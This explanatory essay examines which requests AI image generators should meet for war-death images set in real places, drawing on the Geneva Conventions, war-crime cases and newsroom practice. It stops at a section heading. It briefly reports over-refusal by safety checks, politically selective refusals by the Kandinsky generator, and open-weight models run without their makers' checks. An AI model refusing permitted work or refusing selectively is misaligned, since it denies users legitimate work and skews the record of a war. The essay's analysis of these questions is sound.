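# AI-Generated Images of War Deaths in Real Places: What Image Generators Should Make and Refuse

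## The question and the kinds of request it covers

An image generator is an AI system that makes or edits pictures from a written request, sometimes starting from a picture the user supplies. Its output is called a synthetic image, even if it is a photograph that the generator altered only in part. Some users ask for war-death images, which are pictures of people killed in armed conflict. They often name a city, sometimes one where the war is still going on. The user may be a teacher, a film director, a human rights investigator, or someone who intends to post the image as news.

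Companies that run image generators have to choose which of these requests to meet, which to meet in a changed form and which to refuse. Their checks sometimes block requests that their rules allow, a failure usually called over-refusal. A refusal also does not always prevent the picture, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose files its maker has published, and run it without the maker's checks.

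### How a request becomes a picture

*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) describes a design that current systems largely share. A text encoder converts the request into lists of numbers. A second component then produces an image that fits those numbers, usually in a compressed form that software expands into pixels at the end. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture is left. An autoregressive model builds the picture out of small visual pieces, predicting each one from those before it, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. FLUX.2, a generator from Black Forest Labs, takes a straighter path from noise to picture than ordinary diffusion, which can save steps.

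None of these methods relies on a record of real events. Abdoli and colleagues note that the designs have no explicit way to represent a requirement such as "exactly four objects"; what appears in the picture comes from a learned relation between words and pixels. A user who asks for nine bodies outside a railway station will get a picture with the right general look, but it may not show nine bodies. The setting can also be wrong. In *Generic visuality of war?*, Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025) requested pictures of Ukrainian cities in March 2024, and some pictures of southern cities showed snow-capped mountains in the background.

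Newer systems have partly fixed this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that searches the web and reasons about the request before drawing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that, without a search, the model could not accurately render events after December 2025. For a war in progress, searching can help a generator get the streets and the season right, but the dead in the picture are still invented.

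Companies add checks before and after an image is generated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists one check on the request before generation starts, another on any text and pictures going into the generator, and another on the finished image before the user sees it. A model that runs such checks and can block what it flags is called a safety classifier.

A picture is photorealistic if an ordinary viewer could take it for a photograph, which depends a good deal on the viewer and the subject. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) had 165 people sort real photographs from synthetic ones. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but Pavão had deliberately picked difficult cases. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people's accuracy on AI-made portraits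 is about 85%.

The closest evidence on whether people can recognise synthetic images of war comes from *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 192 people in two groups. One group judged everyday scenes and recognised 58% of the synthetic images. The other judged six newsworthy kinds of scene, including war and conflict, and recognised just under 40%. Before any practice, the second group recognised only 23% of the synthetic images that had passed through messaging and social apps. There is no separate figure for war, and the newsworthy scenes came from 2024 generators. The researchers also filtered those images for unsafe content, which probably removed the bloodiest, so the result is only indirect evidence of how people would judge a photorealistic image of a corpse.

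### Why a rule against gore does not settle the matter

Most image generators have company rules on gore, which depend on how much injury is visible. Those rules are not enough for war-death images, which are difficult because they combine realism, a real place and a human death. An image can have all three with hardly any blood.

A photorealistic corpse in no particular place could be a still from a horror film, and paintings of massacres in real towns belong to a very old genre. But a photorealistic picture of the dead in a real place looks like evidence that particular people died there, and often that someone in particular killed them. Such a picture is a fabricated atrocity image when someone presents it as evidence of a killing or cruelty that it does not record. The definition therefore depends on how someone presents the picture after it leaves the generator, when the company may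 be unable to see it.

An image of covered bodies in a row outside a recognisable hospital would pass most gore rules and could still do great harm. A test by Makhortykh and Bareikytė shows that a picture of war can be badly wrong without showing any injury. They asked for "a professional photo" of each of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns being attacked, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. Midjourney, an American generator, made a picture for every request, including NATO attacks on Ukrainian cities and Russian occupations of Kyiv, Lviv and Kharkiv, none of which took place. The pictures contained no graphic images of the dead or wounded. For Mariupol and Popasna, which Russian forces had destroyed and occupied, Midjourney produced handsome, intact cities with Orthodox churches. The generators have changed since March 2024, but gore rules would still miss false pictures that show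 no injuries.

The rule misfires in the other direction too. A bloody painting of a battle from 1942 may trip it while deceiving nobody.

### Four wrongs

It helps to separate four wrongs that a war-death image can do, because they depend on different features of the picture.

One risk is that viewers mistake the synthetic image for a photograph and believe in deaths that did not happen, or that happened differently. The image has to be realistic for this to happen, since few people mistake an oil painting for news. Linking it to a real place makes the false belief specific and the picture useful to one side of a war. But the request doesn't have to name the place, because whoever posts a picture of an anonymous ruined street can add the city's name in the caption. Nor does the picture have to show an identifiable person, since invented faces deceive viewers equally well.

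Degrading a real dead person is a separate wrong, and it depends on whether viewers can tell who the person is. Santini (2025), in *Visual representation of armed conflict-related deaths*, describes a drift in visual culture towards close-up pictures of suffering in which the individual is recognisable, and treats the dignity of the dead as a legal concern in its own right. Realism makes this wrong worse, but even a crude cartoon of a named dead soldier can humiliate him and hurt his family. Place matters only indirectly, by helping viewers identify the dead. If eleven people died in a village on a certain day, the village and the date point to those eleven, even when the generator has made up the faces.

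Another wrong is distress to viewers, the main concern of gore rules. It grows with realism and visible injury, and it needs no identifiable victim. The place shown matters little, except to viewers who come from there or have relatives there. Synthetic origin adds less to this wrong than to the others, because real photographs of war distress people at least as much. A related worry is that viewers stop feeling anything. Santini traces this worry to 1888, when Gustave Moynier, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), complained that telegraph reports from battlefields had left the public weary of them.

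The remaining wrong is damage to the record of a war, the pictures and documents from which courts, historians and the public learn what happened. To do this damage, a fake must look realistic and be linked to a real place or event, but nobody has to believe it. Once people know that fakes are common, a wrongdoer can dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. After the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, for example, synthetic images mixed with genuine ones and made the genuine ones easier to doubt. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that his team can still establish the facts, but it takes longer.

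It is hard to say how far ordinary viewers have already moved towards disbelief, because how suspicious people say they are seems to differ from how they judge actual pictures. In the study by Li and colleagues, 89% of the group that judged newsworthy scenes said they lean towards calling a picture AI-generated when unsure. Yet the same group accepted most of the synthetic images in the test as real.

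AI images may not need to be photorealistic to damage the record of a war gradually. Laba, Roman and Parmelee, who study AI images of the war in Ukraine, argue that repeated portrayals of a war can cultivate assumptions about it. Refusals can also distort how a war is portrayed. Kandinsky, a generator from the majority state-owned Russian bank Sber, blocked every request that Makhortykh and Bareikytė made for images of Russia attacking Ukrainian cities, but produced some images of NATO attacking them.

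### Gardner's moved corpse

Photographers staged pictures of war deaths long before AI image generators existed. On July 6, 1863, three days after the American Civil War's Battle of Gettysburg ended, Alexander Gardner and his assistant Timothy O'Sullivan photographed a dead Confederate soldier in Devil's Den, a rocky part of the battlefield. They then moved the corpse more than 40 yards to a more dramatic position and photographed it again, as Bustard recounts in *The true story behind the Gettysburg sharpshooter*. Scott Fink, writing for HistoryNet, gives a later estimate of 72 yards. Gardner propped up the head to face the camera and laid a rifle by the body, according to MoMA's *Home of a Rebel Sharpshooter, Gettysburg*, which adds that such staging was "not uncommon at the time".

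Gardner wrote in his caption that a sharpshooter had died slowly, thinking of his family, and that his body and gun were still there in November. The man was most likely an ordinary infantryman, and the rifle was probably a prop. In 1961 the illustrator Frederick Ray became the first to point out in print that the same corpse appeared in two places. In 1975 the historian William Frassanito compared the plates with the terrain and worked out where the body had first lain. A rival theory is that the photographers began at the stone wall and moved the body away from it, but Fink finds the theory's main witness unreliable.

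The death and the battle were real, but Gardner invented the position, the weapon and the story, and a rule about gore would not have covered any of these. He also used a real man's body. In 1911 one family claimed the soldier as their relative Andrew Hoge, but Hoge's regiment had not been near there. Fink has since proposed John Rutherford Ash of the 2nd Georgia Infantry, but grants that this may never be proven.

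Photographers staged war deaths with living people as early as 1863. Mathew Brady, Gardner's former employer, reached Gettysburg after the burials and had an assistant lie down and play dead. At Petersburg, a photographer named Roche apparently did the same with his teamster, who appears alive in the same clothes in another picture, according to a separate HistoryNet article.

Still, each of these men had to travel to the battlefield with a camera and find someone to lie in front of it. An image generator requires none of this. An image from OpenAI's April 2026 model typically costs between $0.04 and $0.35, according to The Next Web. By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, by the company's count in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026). Presumably only a very small share of those show war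 dead, but at that volume even a very small share would be many images.

A synthetic image can also circulate while the battle it purports to show is still going on, whereas *Harper's Weekly*, a national newspaper, printed Gardner's Gettysburg views only in 1865, when the war was over. A synthetic image is also harder to expose the way Ray and Frassanito exposed Gardner, using other plates of the same body in another spot. A generator leaves no such plates, and a user can generate more views of the invented scene from other angles, so that several people seem to have photographed it.

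### Six requests

The following requests cover most of the ground.

- (A) A news-style photograph of dead civilians in a named city in a current war.
- (B) A photorealistic scene of the dead at Stalingrad, for a school lesson.
- (C) A film storyboard, the sequence of frames from which a director plans a scene, showing a massacre in a real town.
- (D) A reconstruction, from survivors' testimony, of a killing that no camera recorded.
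- (E) An edit of a photograph of a real, identifiable soldier who is dead or a prisoner.
- (F) Request A, as a painting.

Request A has a commercial precedent. In 2023, the picture library Adobe Stock drew criticism for selling photorealistic AI images of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. *Generic War Imaginaries*, by Gemini, Brilli and Spaggiari, treats the affair as a challenge to the documentary role of news photography.

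B depicts Stalingrad, a battle that ended in 1943, so it is less contentious than a request about a current war. But real photographs of the Stalingrad dead exist, and a synthetic one that leaves the classroom could get mixed in with them. In both B and C, the user gives an honest purpose that the company can't easily check. A storyboard can be a rough sketch or a set of frames that look like photographs, and the word "storyboard" alone doesn't show which one the user wants.

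Type D requests are for generated images of real killings. Survivors may remember a doorway, a uniform and the order in which people fell, but the generator has to fill in the light, the faces and everything else based on how such scenes looked in its training data. A viewer cannot tell which details came from testimony and which the generator added.

Request E is the only one that begins with an actual person, and it covers very different edits. One user wants to add wounds or a humiliating pose, while another wants to blur the face so the family does not have to see it in a newspaper.

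Request F has the same city, war and dead as request A and differs only in style, so it is the clearest test of how much realism matters. But image generators also edit pictures, so a user who has the painting can upload it and ask for the same scene as a photograph.

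## What the Geneva Conventions protect

International humanitarian law, the law of war, consists chiefly of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols. Very little of it concerns pictures. The rule that matters most for war-death images appears in Article 13 of the Third Convention, on prisoners of war, and Article 27 of the Fourth, on civilians in enemy hands. It requires whoever holds these people to protect them "against insults and public curiosity".

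### Whom the rule protects

A prisoner of war is, roughly, a member of the armed forces who falls into the hands of an enemy state during a war between states. The Fourth Convention covers people in the hands of a warring or occupying state of which they are not nationals. Both protections require the person to be in enemy hands, so if a missile kills a family in a city that their own government controls and a neighbour photographs the bodies, the rule does not apply, however cruel the picture is. The rule therefore leaves out many war deaths, including those of most civilians killed by bombardment in their own cities.

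Public curiosity means the exposure of a captive to onlookers. The drafters of 1949 were probably thinking of prisoners marched through the streets past a jeering crowd, according to the UK Government's *'Public curiosity' in the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (2007), an interpretation it developed with the British Red Cross. Television soon let captors show prisoners to a larger audience. David Wallace and Shane Reeves, two professors of military law, list examples in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025). During the Vietnam War, captors put American pilots on television and forced them to make anti-American statements. In the first Gulf War, Iraqi television showed two captured British airmen, injured and dishevelled.

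Ramin Mahnad, a senior legal adviser at the ICRC, says the rule protects prisoners' dignity and their safety, both in captivity and afterwards. Soldiers fight because they owe a duty to a state, not out of personal malice, and a degree of anonymity keeps the enemy's public from shaming them as individuals. People at home may attack a returned prisoner or his family just because he surrendered, and footage of him chatting with his guards makes that more likely. A prisoner's consent to appear makes no difference, because his wellbeing depends entirely on the people filming him and the Convention forbids prisoners to renounce their rights under it.

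### Photographs, social media and the dead

Neither article mentions photographs. The ICRC applies them to modern media in its commentaries, which explain the Conventions article by article and which courts and governments take seriously but aren't bound by. Its 2020 commentary on the Third Convention extends the rule to photographs, video, recordings of interrogations, private letters and other personal data, on any public channel, including the internet. Santini points out that lawyers had been unsure whether the rule prohibited publishing any picture of a prisoner or only degrading ones published to humiliate. Under the 2020 reading, publishing a picture can break the rule even if the picture isn't insulting and the publisher means no harm.

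The same commentary extends the protection to dead prisoners and to identifiable pictures of their bodies. Mahnad describes the protected group more broadly, including "deceased combatants in the hands of the enemy". That wording would cover a soldier killed in the fighting whose body the enemy then collected, even though he was never a prisoner.

The ICRC's explanation of the rule for civilians dated from 1958 until it updated its commentary on the Fourth Convention in 2025. Santini, writing shortly before the update, expected the newer reading to carry over to civilians. It did so for digital and social media, which the ICRC now describes as covered by the prohibition. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC’s GC IV 2025 Commentary* criticises the ICRC for deciding too quickly that data counts as property, but agrees with its conclusion on public curiosity.

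The ICRC takes "public" to mean anyone not directly involved in handling the prisoner, including other soldiers of the army that holds him. The Lieber Institute article notes that Sean Watts, a scholar of the law of war, has urged caution about such broad readings. His doubt could matter for a photograph that soldiers pass around a barracks, but it hardly matters for one that anyone in the world can see.

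### The test for publishing a picture

Mahnad sets out how the 2020 commentary would have a government or an editor decide.

1. Does the material allow anyone to identify an individual prisoner? If so, presume that it exposes the prisoner to public curiosity, and do not transmit, publish or broadcast it.
2. Is there a strong reason to reveal who the prisoner is? The public may have an interest in knowing, because the prisoner is very senior or because prosecutors want him. Or the prisoner may have a vital interest in it himself, for instance if he has gone missing. Publication is then allowed, as long as it respects his dignity.
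3. Does the picture show prisoners in a humiliating or degrading situation? Publish it only for a compelling public interest, such as exposing serious violations of the law of war, and only if it does not disclose who they are.

Together, these conditions never permit a degrading picture of an identifiable prisoner. An editor may publish the face of a captured general whom a court wants for war crimes, or a picture of starved prisoners in a camp with their faces hidden. In 2005 a British tabloid printed a photograph of the captive Saddam Hussein in his underwear, which the US military condemned. Everyone knew who he was, and the public had good reason to care about his captivity, but the tabloid could have reported on it without showing him undressed.

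The British interpretation of 2007 was already nearly the same. Under it, identifiable images of prisoners should not normally appear, and images that undermine their dignity should appear only exceptionally, with identities protected. It has no separate exception for a prisoner who goes missing. The British government endorsed most of the test while it had troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, which suggests that the test is more than a humanitarian organisation's wish.

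One objection is that publicity protects prisoners, because a captor who has shown a man alive on television will find it harder to make him disappear. The ICRC answers that the Convention provides other ways to prove that a prisoner is alive, including capture cards sent to his family, letters and ICRC visits. A captor willing to broadcast a prisoner could just as easily send the card. The objection is stronger when a state denies holding someone and a guard leaks his picture, but the exception for missing prisoners covers that case. Photographs also help to convict war criminals, as they did at Nuremberg, which is a good reason to give them to prosecutors but a weaker reason to publish them.

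Santini finds two other weaknesses. The law sets a high bar for "public interest" but does not define the term well. Hiding a face also does nothing about where the picture appears, what surrounds it or how it affects the people who see it.

### Two North Korean prisoners

Around January 9, 2025, Ukrainian forces captured two North Korean soldiers in Russia's Kursk region, where North Korea had sent troops to fight for Russia. They were reportedly the first North Korean soldiers Ukraine had taken alive. Ukraine moved them to Kyiv and released photographs, biographical details and a video of their interrogation. Both men looked hurt and frightened.

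Anyone could identify the two North Korean prisoners, so the presumption against publication applied. Neither seems to have been a senior commander or a fugitive from justice. Secrecy was in their vital interest, because North Korea punishes disloyalty and may punish their families too. Wallace and Reeves accept the public interest in proof that North Korean troops had joined the war as a possible motive, but conclude that the harm to the men far outweighed it, partly because Ukraine could have blurred their faces and disguised their voices. In their view, the release appears to have violated Article 13.

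South Korea could have vouched that Ukraine's prisoners were North Korean without their faces being shown to the world. Its intelligence service was already helping with interpreters, so the South Korean government had access to the prisoners, and it had every reason to check who they were. Its confirmation could have addressed the objection, which Ukraine's supporters might raise, that a blurred face proves less because anybody can call a blurred man North Korean.

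### Who has to obey

The Conventions bind states, not newspapers, social media platforms or companies that run image generators. The ICRC holds that even states outside the war are bound, because all states have promised to "ensure respect" for the Conventions and to suppress breaches. According to the passage of the 2025 commentary that Just Security quotes, the warring parties must "exercise due diligence" to prevent the media, including platforms, from exposing protected people. Mahnad asks platforms to remove images of prisoners and fallen combatants systematically, as far as feasible, and asks news organisations to show the restraint they use for children and victims of sexual violence. These requests are not binding, so a state needs its own law to force a company to comply.

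Human rights law and national law fill some of this gap. The European Court of Human Rights once considered a French magazine's photograph of the body of a prefect, a senior state official, who had died violently, and gave weight to the family's trauma and the magazine's wide circulation. Santini argues that a social media post would carry an even heavier responsibility, since it can reach more people and may circulate forever. But this case law mostly protects surviving relatives, and in a war there may be none, or none anyone can find. Some countries go further. German courts recognise a dignity that outlasts death, and Spanish law allows relatives or a public prosecutor to act when someone harms a dead person's memory.

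### Pictures of corpses as war crimes

Other rules protect the dead regardless of which side holds their bodies. Warring parties must search for the dead, bury them respectfully and prevent anyone from robbing or mutilating them. Most breaches of these duties do not make an individual criminally liable. The main exception is the war crime of outrages upon personal dignity, which applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. According to *The war crime of outrages against the personal dignity of the dead* (Gureghian Hall, 2025), the accused must have humiliated, degraded or otherwise violated the dignity of a person, so severely that people would generally recognise it as an outrage. A footnote in the International Criminal Court's list of elements adds that "persons" can include the dead, and that the victim need not be aware of the humiliation.

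That court had not yet tried anyone for such a crime against the dead when Gureghian Hall wrote. The decisions come from European courts trying people who had fought in Iraq and Syria or had allegedly belonged to armed groups there. Most of the accused had posted the evidence on Facebook themselves.

| Court | What the pictures showed | What the court treated as the crime | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
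| Frankfurt, Germany, 2016 | A jihadist with the severed heads of two Syrian soldiers on spikes | Posing with the heads | 2 years |
| Kanta-Häme, Finland, 2016 | An Iraqi sergeant crouching by a severed head | Posting the photograph | Suspended |
| Södertörn, Sweden, 2017 | A former Syrian soldier with his foot on a corpse | The pose and the posting | 8 months |
| Helsinki, Finland, 2019 | An Iraqi soldier beheading a corpse, then making a victory sign | The beheading, the filming and the posting | 1.5 years, conditional |
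| Supreme Court of Sweden, 2021 | A former Iraqi soldier beside corpses | The pose and the posting | 1 year |
| Gothenburg, Sweden, 2023 | A severed head and mutilated corpses | Posting the pictures with degrading comments | 3 months |

Most sentences in such cases were two years or less. A German court gave a member of Islamic State eight and a half years, but he had helped mutilate a corpse on video and faced other charges.

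The courts agree that the dead can be victims, but they disagree about which act wronged them. The Frankfurt judges treated the pose as the crime because it turned a human body into a trophy. The Kanta-Häme court focused on the posting, because a very large number of Facebook users could see the photograph. The Gothenburg judges could not establish that the accused woman had mutilated anyone or appeared in the pictures, but they convicted her for posting them with comments, one of which presented the dead person as a trophy.

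Courts have limited what counts as a violation. Sweden's Supreme Court held that merely appearing in a picture with corpses is not severe enough. A Dutch court acquitted a man on a charge of privately forwarding a degrading photograph to one other person. The Hague Court of Appeal went further in 2022 and overturned a conviction over a YouTube video in which fighters kicked and spat on dead soldiers, reasoning that the abuse was brief and left the bodies intact. Gureghian Hall calls that judgment deeply flawed, and the criticism has some merit, since international courts have never required the harm to last.

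*Digital Dignity in Death*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that prosecutors are unlikely to pursue private citizens who post pictures of the dead. Its example is a photograph of four soldiers in an open mass grave. The person who tweeted it might have wanted to document the war, rebut an enemy's claim or degrade the men. The convictions do not really refute this argument, because in nearly all of them the accused had posed with the bodies or mocked them, which left little doubt about the motive.

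Some scholars reject the whole line of cases. Kai Ambos and Lars Berster, two specialists in international criminal law, argue that the relevant part of the Geneva Conventions does not protect the dead, and that states put the dead in a footnote because they disagreed about including them. Gureghian Hall replies that the drafting records show no such disagreement, and that the highest courts of Germany and Sweden have found the protection in customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Gureghian Hall has the stronger argument about the current law. The philosophical objection is harder to dismiss, because most writers on the subject doubt that the dead have interests that anyone can harm. One response is that the wrong is done to the person as they were when alive, who would have strongly objected to such treatment after death.

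### Whether the rules reach synthetic images

Neither Article 13 nor Article 27 mentions synthetic images, and neither do the passages of the commentaries that Mahnad, Santini and Just Security discuss. Santini mentions AI only as a threat to the reliability of evidence. Whether the articles cover synthetic images therefore has to be worked out from their wording and purpose, and the answer depends heavily on whether the picture shows a real person.

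Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a prisoner of war and asks an image generator to add bruises or a humiliating pose. If the state holding the prisoner publishes the result, the existing rule very probably covers it. The man is recognisable, and the presumption applies to any material that allows identification. Article 13 also prohibits insults, and a faked humiliation is surely an insult. Both purposes of the rule still apply because the face is his, although a lawyer for the state could argue that the rule concerns the "disclosure" of images and that a fake discloses nothing. A fabricated picture of a prisoner laughing with his captors, for example, could get him killed at home as easily as a real one. For the same reason, the rule should cover a wholly synthetic picture of a named prisoner, though the wording gives less support there because the picture isn't based on a photograph.

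Some edits help the prisoner. Mahnad recommends that news organisations blur prisoners' faces, and an image generator that refused every edit to a photograph of a prisoner would refuse that too. The Conventions do not bind the company behind the generator, but they give it a good reason to consider how an edit would affect the person in the photograph.

A more serious question is whether altering and posting a photograph of a corpse could be a war crime. A soldier might generate a picture of himself with his foot on the chest of a real dead man whose body he has never been near. If the crime is posing with the body, as the Frankfurt court held, it is hard to see what he has done to the dead man. If the crime is showing the dead man to a large audience as a trophy, a fake does that just as well, and the Gothenburg conviction is the nearest precedent. But every picture in the cases that Gureghian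 Hall describes recorded something that had happened to a real corpse. The Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that a faked degradation is a degradation, not just that it resembles one.

The prosecutor would have a stronger case if the wrong is done to the person who once lived, because most people would presumably object to a fake picture showing their corpse as a trophy about as much as to a real one. In Ambos and Berster's view, the case would fail at the start, since the dead man is not a protected person.

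The two other scholars disagree about what the accused must have intended or known. Santini thinks the national courts have in effect required an intention to humiliate, which they infer from smiles and victory signs. Gureghian Hall thinks it is enough that the accused knew the act could humiliate. The difference would matter for an activist who made a dead soldier's wounds look worse to protest against the war. A war crime also needs a connection to an armed conflict, so a teenager in an uninvolved country who makes such pictures for shock value is unlikely to be committing one.

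These rules fit an invented body in a real place much less well. A photorealistic picture of nine dead civilians outside a real railway station shows no real captive or corpse, so there is nobody for the Conventions to protect from exposure and no victim of the war crime. A picture comes closest to being an exception when its place and date point to people who really died there. One could argue that it depicts those people and exposes them even with the wrong faces, but this analogy is fairly weak because a viewer learns nothing true about any of them from the picture.

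A mother may see an invented body online and mistake it for her missing son. If he is alive in an enemy camp, Article 13 protects him, but the picture does not show him, and only his mother has connected it to him. To help families like hers, the Conventions require states to pass on information about prisoners and about the enemy dead in their hands, which reaches relatives through the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency. A false picture of a death can quickly undo that work, but the user who made it has not breached those duties, because they fall on states. Human rights courts have accepted that mistreating a body can amount to inhuman treatment of the family, but those cases involved real bodies, and the law does not clearly prohibit causing similar suffering with an invented image.

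### Lies that the law of war allows

An image of an invented body is wrong mostly because it deceives people, and the law of war allows much deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, as long as they break no other rule of the law of war. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to trust that the law protects him or obliges him to protect others, and then betraying that trust. The standard example is pretending to surrender.

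Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, applies the rule against perfidy to AI-generated video. A fake video of a unit surrendering would be perfidious if the unit used it to attack soldiers who had stopped shooting in response. That seems right, and a synthetic picture of wounded men could be used the same way. Akkuş says a fake order from a commander that lures troops into a trap could also be perfidy. This is less convincing, because the troops trust their commander, not the protection of the law, so the trick looks like an ordinary ruse.

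A fabricated atrocity image is usually meant to sway public opinion or frighten civilians. It is not perfidy, because it does not lead enemy soldiers to lower their guard. Akkuş treats propaganda as a separate matter and notes that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war in their own law. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. A fake image of a massacre is not an act of violence, but it could become part of a threat if an army sent it to the people of a besieged town with the message that they were next.

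## How news editors decide whether to show the dead

News editors have long had to choose which pictures of the dead to show, with little guidance from the law. In the United States, the *New York Times* and the Associated Press (AP), which supplies reports and pictures to other newsrooms, have described their practice in some detail.

The *Times* wrote its guidelines after an outcry. On January 15, 2019, gunmen from the Islamist group Al Shabaab attacked a hotel and office complex in Nairobi and killed 21 people. The paper's first report carried an AP photograph of victims dead in their chairs at a café. It ran while the attack was still going on and people were trying to find their parents, children and friends, Vanessa Okoth-Obbo recalled in Columbia Journalism Review. The *Times* defended the picture but said it would set up a team to review its policy, The Standard reported in *New York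 Times refuses to apologise to Media Council of Kenya*.

iMediaEthics' *NYT, AP, USA Today on Why they published Dead Migrants Photo* quotes the guidelines that followed. Editors should take their time and consult senior colleagues where needed. They should consider how newsworthy the event is, how crucial the photograph is to the story, and how it is likely to affect loved ones, survivors and the community. They should also ask whether they would decide the same way "regardless of who the victims were or where the events occurred".

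### From the camera to the page

An editor has to establish that a picture is genuine and also how the people in it died, which can be harder. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Carolyn Cole of the *Los Angeles Times* photographed two dead children in a morgue. Iraqi officials had brought many journalists to see them, and the paper could not find out what had killed them. In *Images of War* (Robertson, 2004), Colin Crawford, who oversaw the paper's photography, said the editors felt manipulated and left the picture out. They would have run it if a journalist had confirmed that American bombs killed the children.

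The photographer Bradley Secker argues in Nieman Reports' *How Newsrooms Handle Graphic Images of Violence* that an unmanipulated picture with an accurate caption leaves little room for propaganda. The morgue picture suggests he is too optimistic. An accurate caption would have had to state that nobody knew who killed the children, and many readers would have decided for themselves who did.

Once editors trust a picture, they ask whether its news value justifies showing it. Editors at the AP discuss this question for each very graphic image, John Daniszewski, the agency's editor for standards, told Poynter (2023). Barbie Zelizer, who studies news photographs at the University of Pennsylvania, says editors should publish a picture, however distressing, if the story cannot be told without it. Editors also compare a picture with the alternatives. Cheryl Diaz Meyer of the *Dallas Morning News*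 photographed children who had died in a minibus that failed to stop at an American checkpoint. One frame clearly showed a hole in a boy's head. The paper ran a milder one, which Diaz Meyer thought told the same story.

Editors also consider the dead person's identity and family. The journalist Joan Konner, in PBS's *Viewpoints* (2008), asks whether viewers can identify the people in a picture and whether someone has told their families. If not, she would hold the picture back for a reasonable but limited time. Such a delay would have met one of the main Kenyan complaints, though not the complaint that the picture was degrading. The AP has a separate practice for living captives, close to the legal rule on public curiosity. It avoids showing hostages and prisoners in ways that help their captors, and makes occasional exceptions only to establish that someone is alive.

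Editors who decide to publish can also choose how. CBS News may blur the faces of the dead, and it tends to keep the most graphic images out of headlines and promotional clips. When the *Miami Herald* ran a photograph of a Haitian morgue worker holding a dead baby by the leg, it put the picture inside the paper, with a warning and an explanation on the front page. The AP is stricter about what goes straight to the public than about what it sends to other newsrooms, which can apply their own standards. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pushing the envelope* (2022) recounts how Vice News filmed the funeral of an eleven-year-old girl killed by a Russian missile in Kramatorsk, Ukraine, and blurred her face on television but showed it on YouTube.

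Newsrooms refer hard cases to senior staff. In June 2019 the *Times* considered an AP photograph of a Salvadoran father and his 23-month-old daughter, drowned in the Rio Grande. At least a dozen editors discussed it for almost two hours. They checked that the photograph was authentic, judged it important and not gratuitous, and published it on the website and the front page. They kept it off social media, where the *Times* doesn't usually post graphic pictures.

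### The photograph of Joshua Bernard

On August 14, 2009, Taliban fighters ambushed a patrol of US Marines in Dahaneh, a town in southern Afghanistan. A rocket-propelled grenade hit Lance Corporal Joshua Bernard, who was 21, in the legs. Julie Jacobson, an AP photographer travelling with the unit, was also under fire. She photographed him with a long lens as he lay on the ground and two other Marines tried to help him. He later died in surgery.

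Jacobson had signed the military's rules for journalists who travel with its units. Journalists could not identify a casualty until the Pentagon had released the name. They could photograph casualties from a respectful distance or from angles that concealed who the person was. *Behind the Scenes* (Dunlap, 2009) reproduces a journal in which Jacobson remembered the form as requiring both, and noted that Bernard's face was visible. She sent the picture to New York anyway, to start a discussion. Santiago Lyon, the AP's director of photography, said the agency had been careful to respect "the letter" of the rules. His defence seems to depend on the rules requiring only one of the two conditions.

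The AP waited until the family had buried Bernard in Maine. A reporter then visited his parents and showed them the pictures. They asked the agency not to use them, and his father later repeated the request more forcefully by telephone because he believed distributing the photograph would dishonour his son's memory. The AP regarded the visit as a courtesy. "We did not ask permission," Daniszewski said in the AP's own report on the dispute.

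Early on Thursday, September 3, the agency sent the picture to its subscribers under an embargo until just after midnight, to give editors time to decide whether to publish it. It came with a long article, Jacobson's journal, and photographs of Bernard's military life and his memorial service. Online, the image stayed hidden unless a website's operator allowed it or a reader clicked to see it, according to a statement by the Associated Press (2009).

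Defense Secretary Robert Gates telephoned the AP's president, Tom Curley, that day. "I'm begging you to defer to the wishes of the family," he said (Office of the Secretary of War Public Affairs, *Gates Objects to News Photo of Dying Marine*, 2009). He then sent a letter accusing the agency of lacking "compassion and common sense", and added that the issue was decency, not law. Curley asked his editors to reconsider, and they decided to go ahead with the photo.

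Daniszewski called the photograph of Bernard "a part of the war we needed to cover and convey". He and Lyon said that Americans had seen very few pictures of their own casualties in eight years of war, and that a public given only names and numbers has a very incomplete idea of what is happening. They also said that Bernard's name, home town and nationality made the war's losses personal for American readers, and that the picture was dim, blurry and grainy, which made his injuries less graphic. Lyon thought a sharper, bloodier picture would have failed because readers would have felt only disgust and learned nothing.

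When the AP checked on Friday, at least 20 papers, including the *Arizona Daily Star*, had put the story on the front page. None had put the picture with it, although Gates had written in his letter of the image on the front pages of American newspapers. The *Star-Ledger* of Newark and the Wheeling *Intelligencer* in West Virginia printed the picture inside, the *Intelligencer* after what it called hours of debate. The *Washington Post* kept it out of the printed paper but eventually put it on its website. The *Portland Press Herald*, in Bernard's home state, refused to run it, calling it "poor taste". The Huffington Post led its site with the picture. A Pentagon spokesman said the vast majority of outlets left it out.

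The photograph probably fails Zelizer's test, since so many front pages told the story without it. But the AP wanted to show what such a death looks like to a public that had hardly ever seen one, and the text could not do that. The harder objection is that publishing the photograph was supposed to benefit the whole country but hurt one family. The AP reduced that harm by waiting, warning readers and telling the parents first, but it could not remove it. Its decision still seems defensible, largely because the picture was true, which neither Gates nor Bernard's father disputed.

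### Restraint and sanitised war

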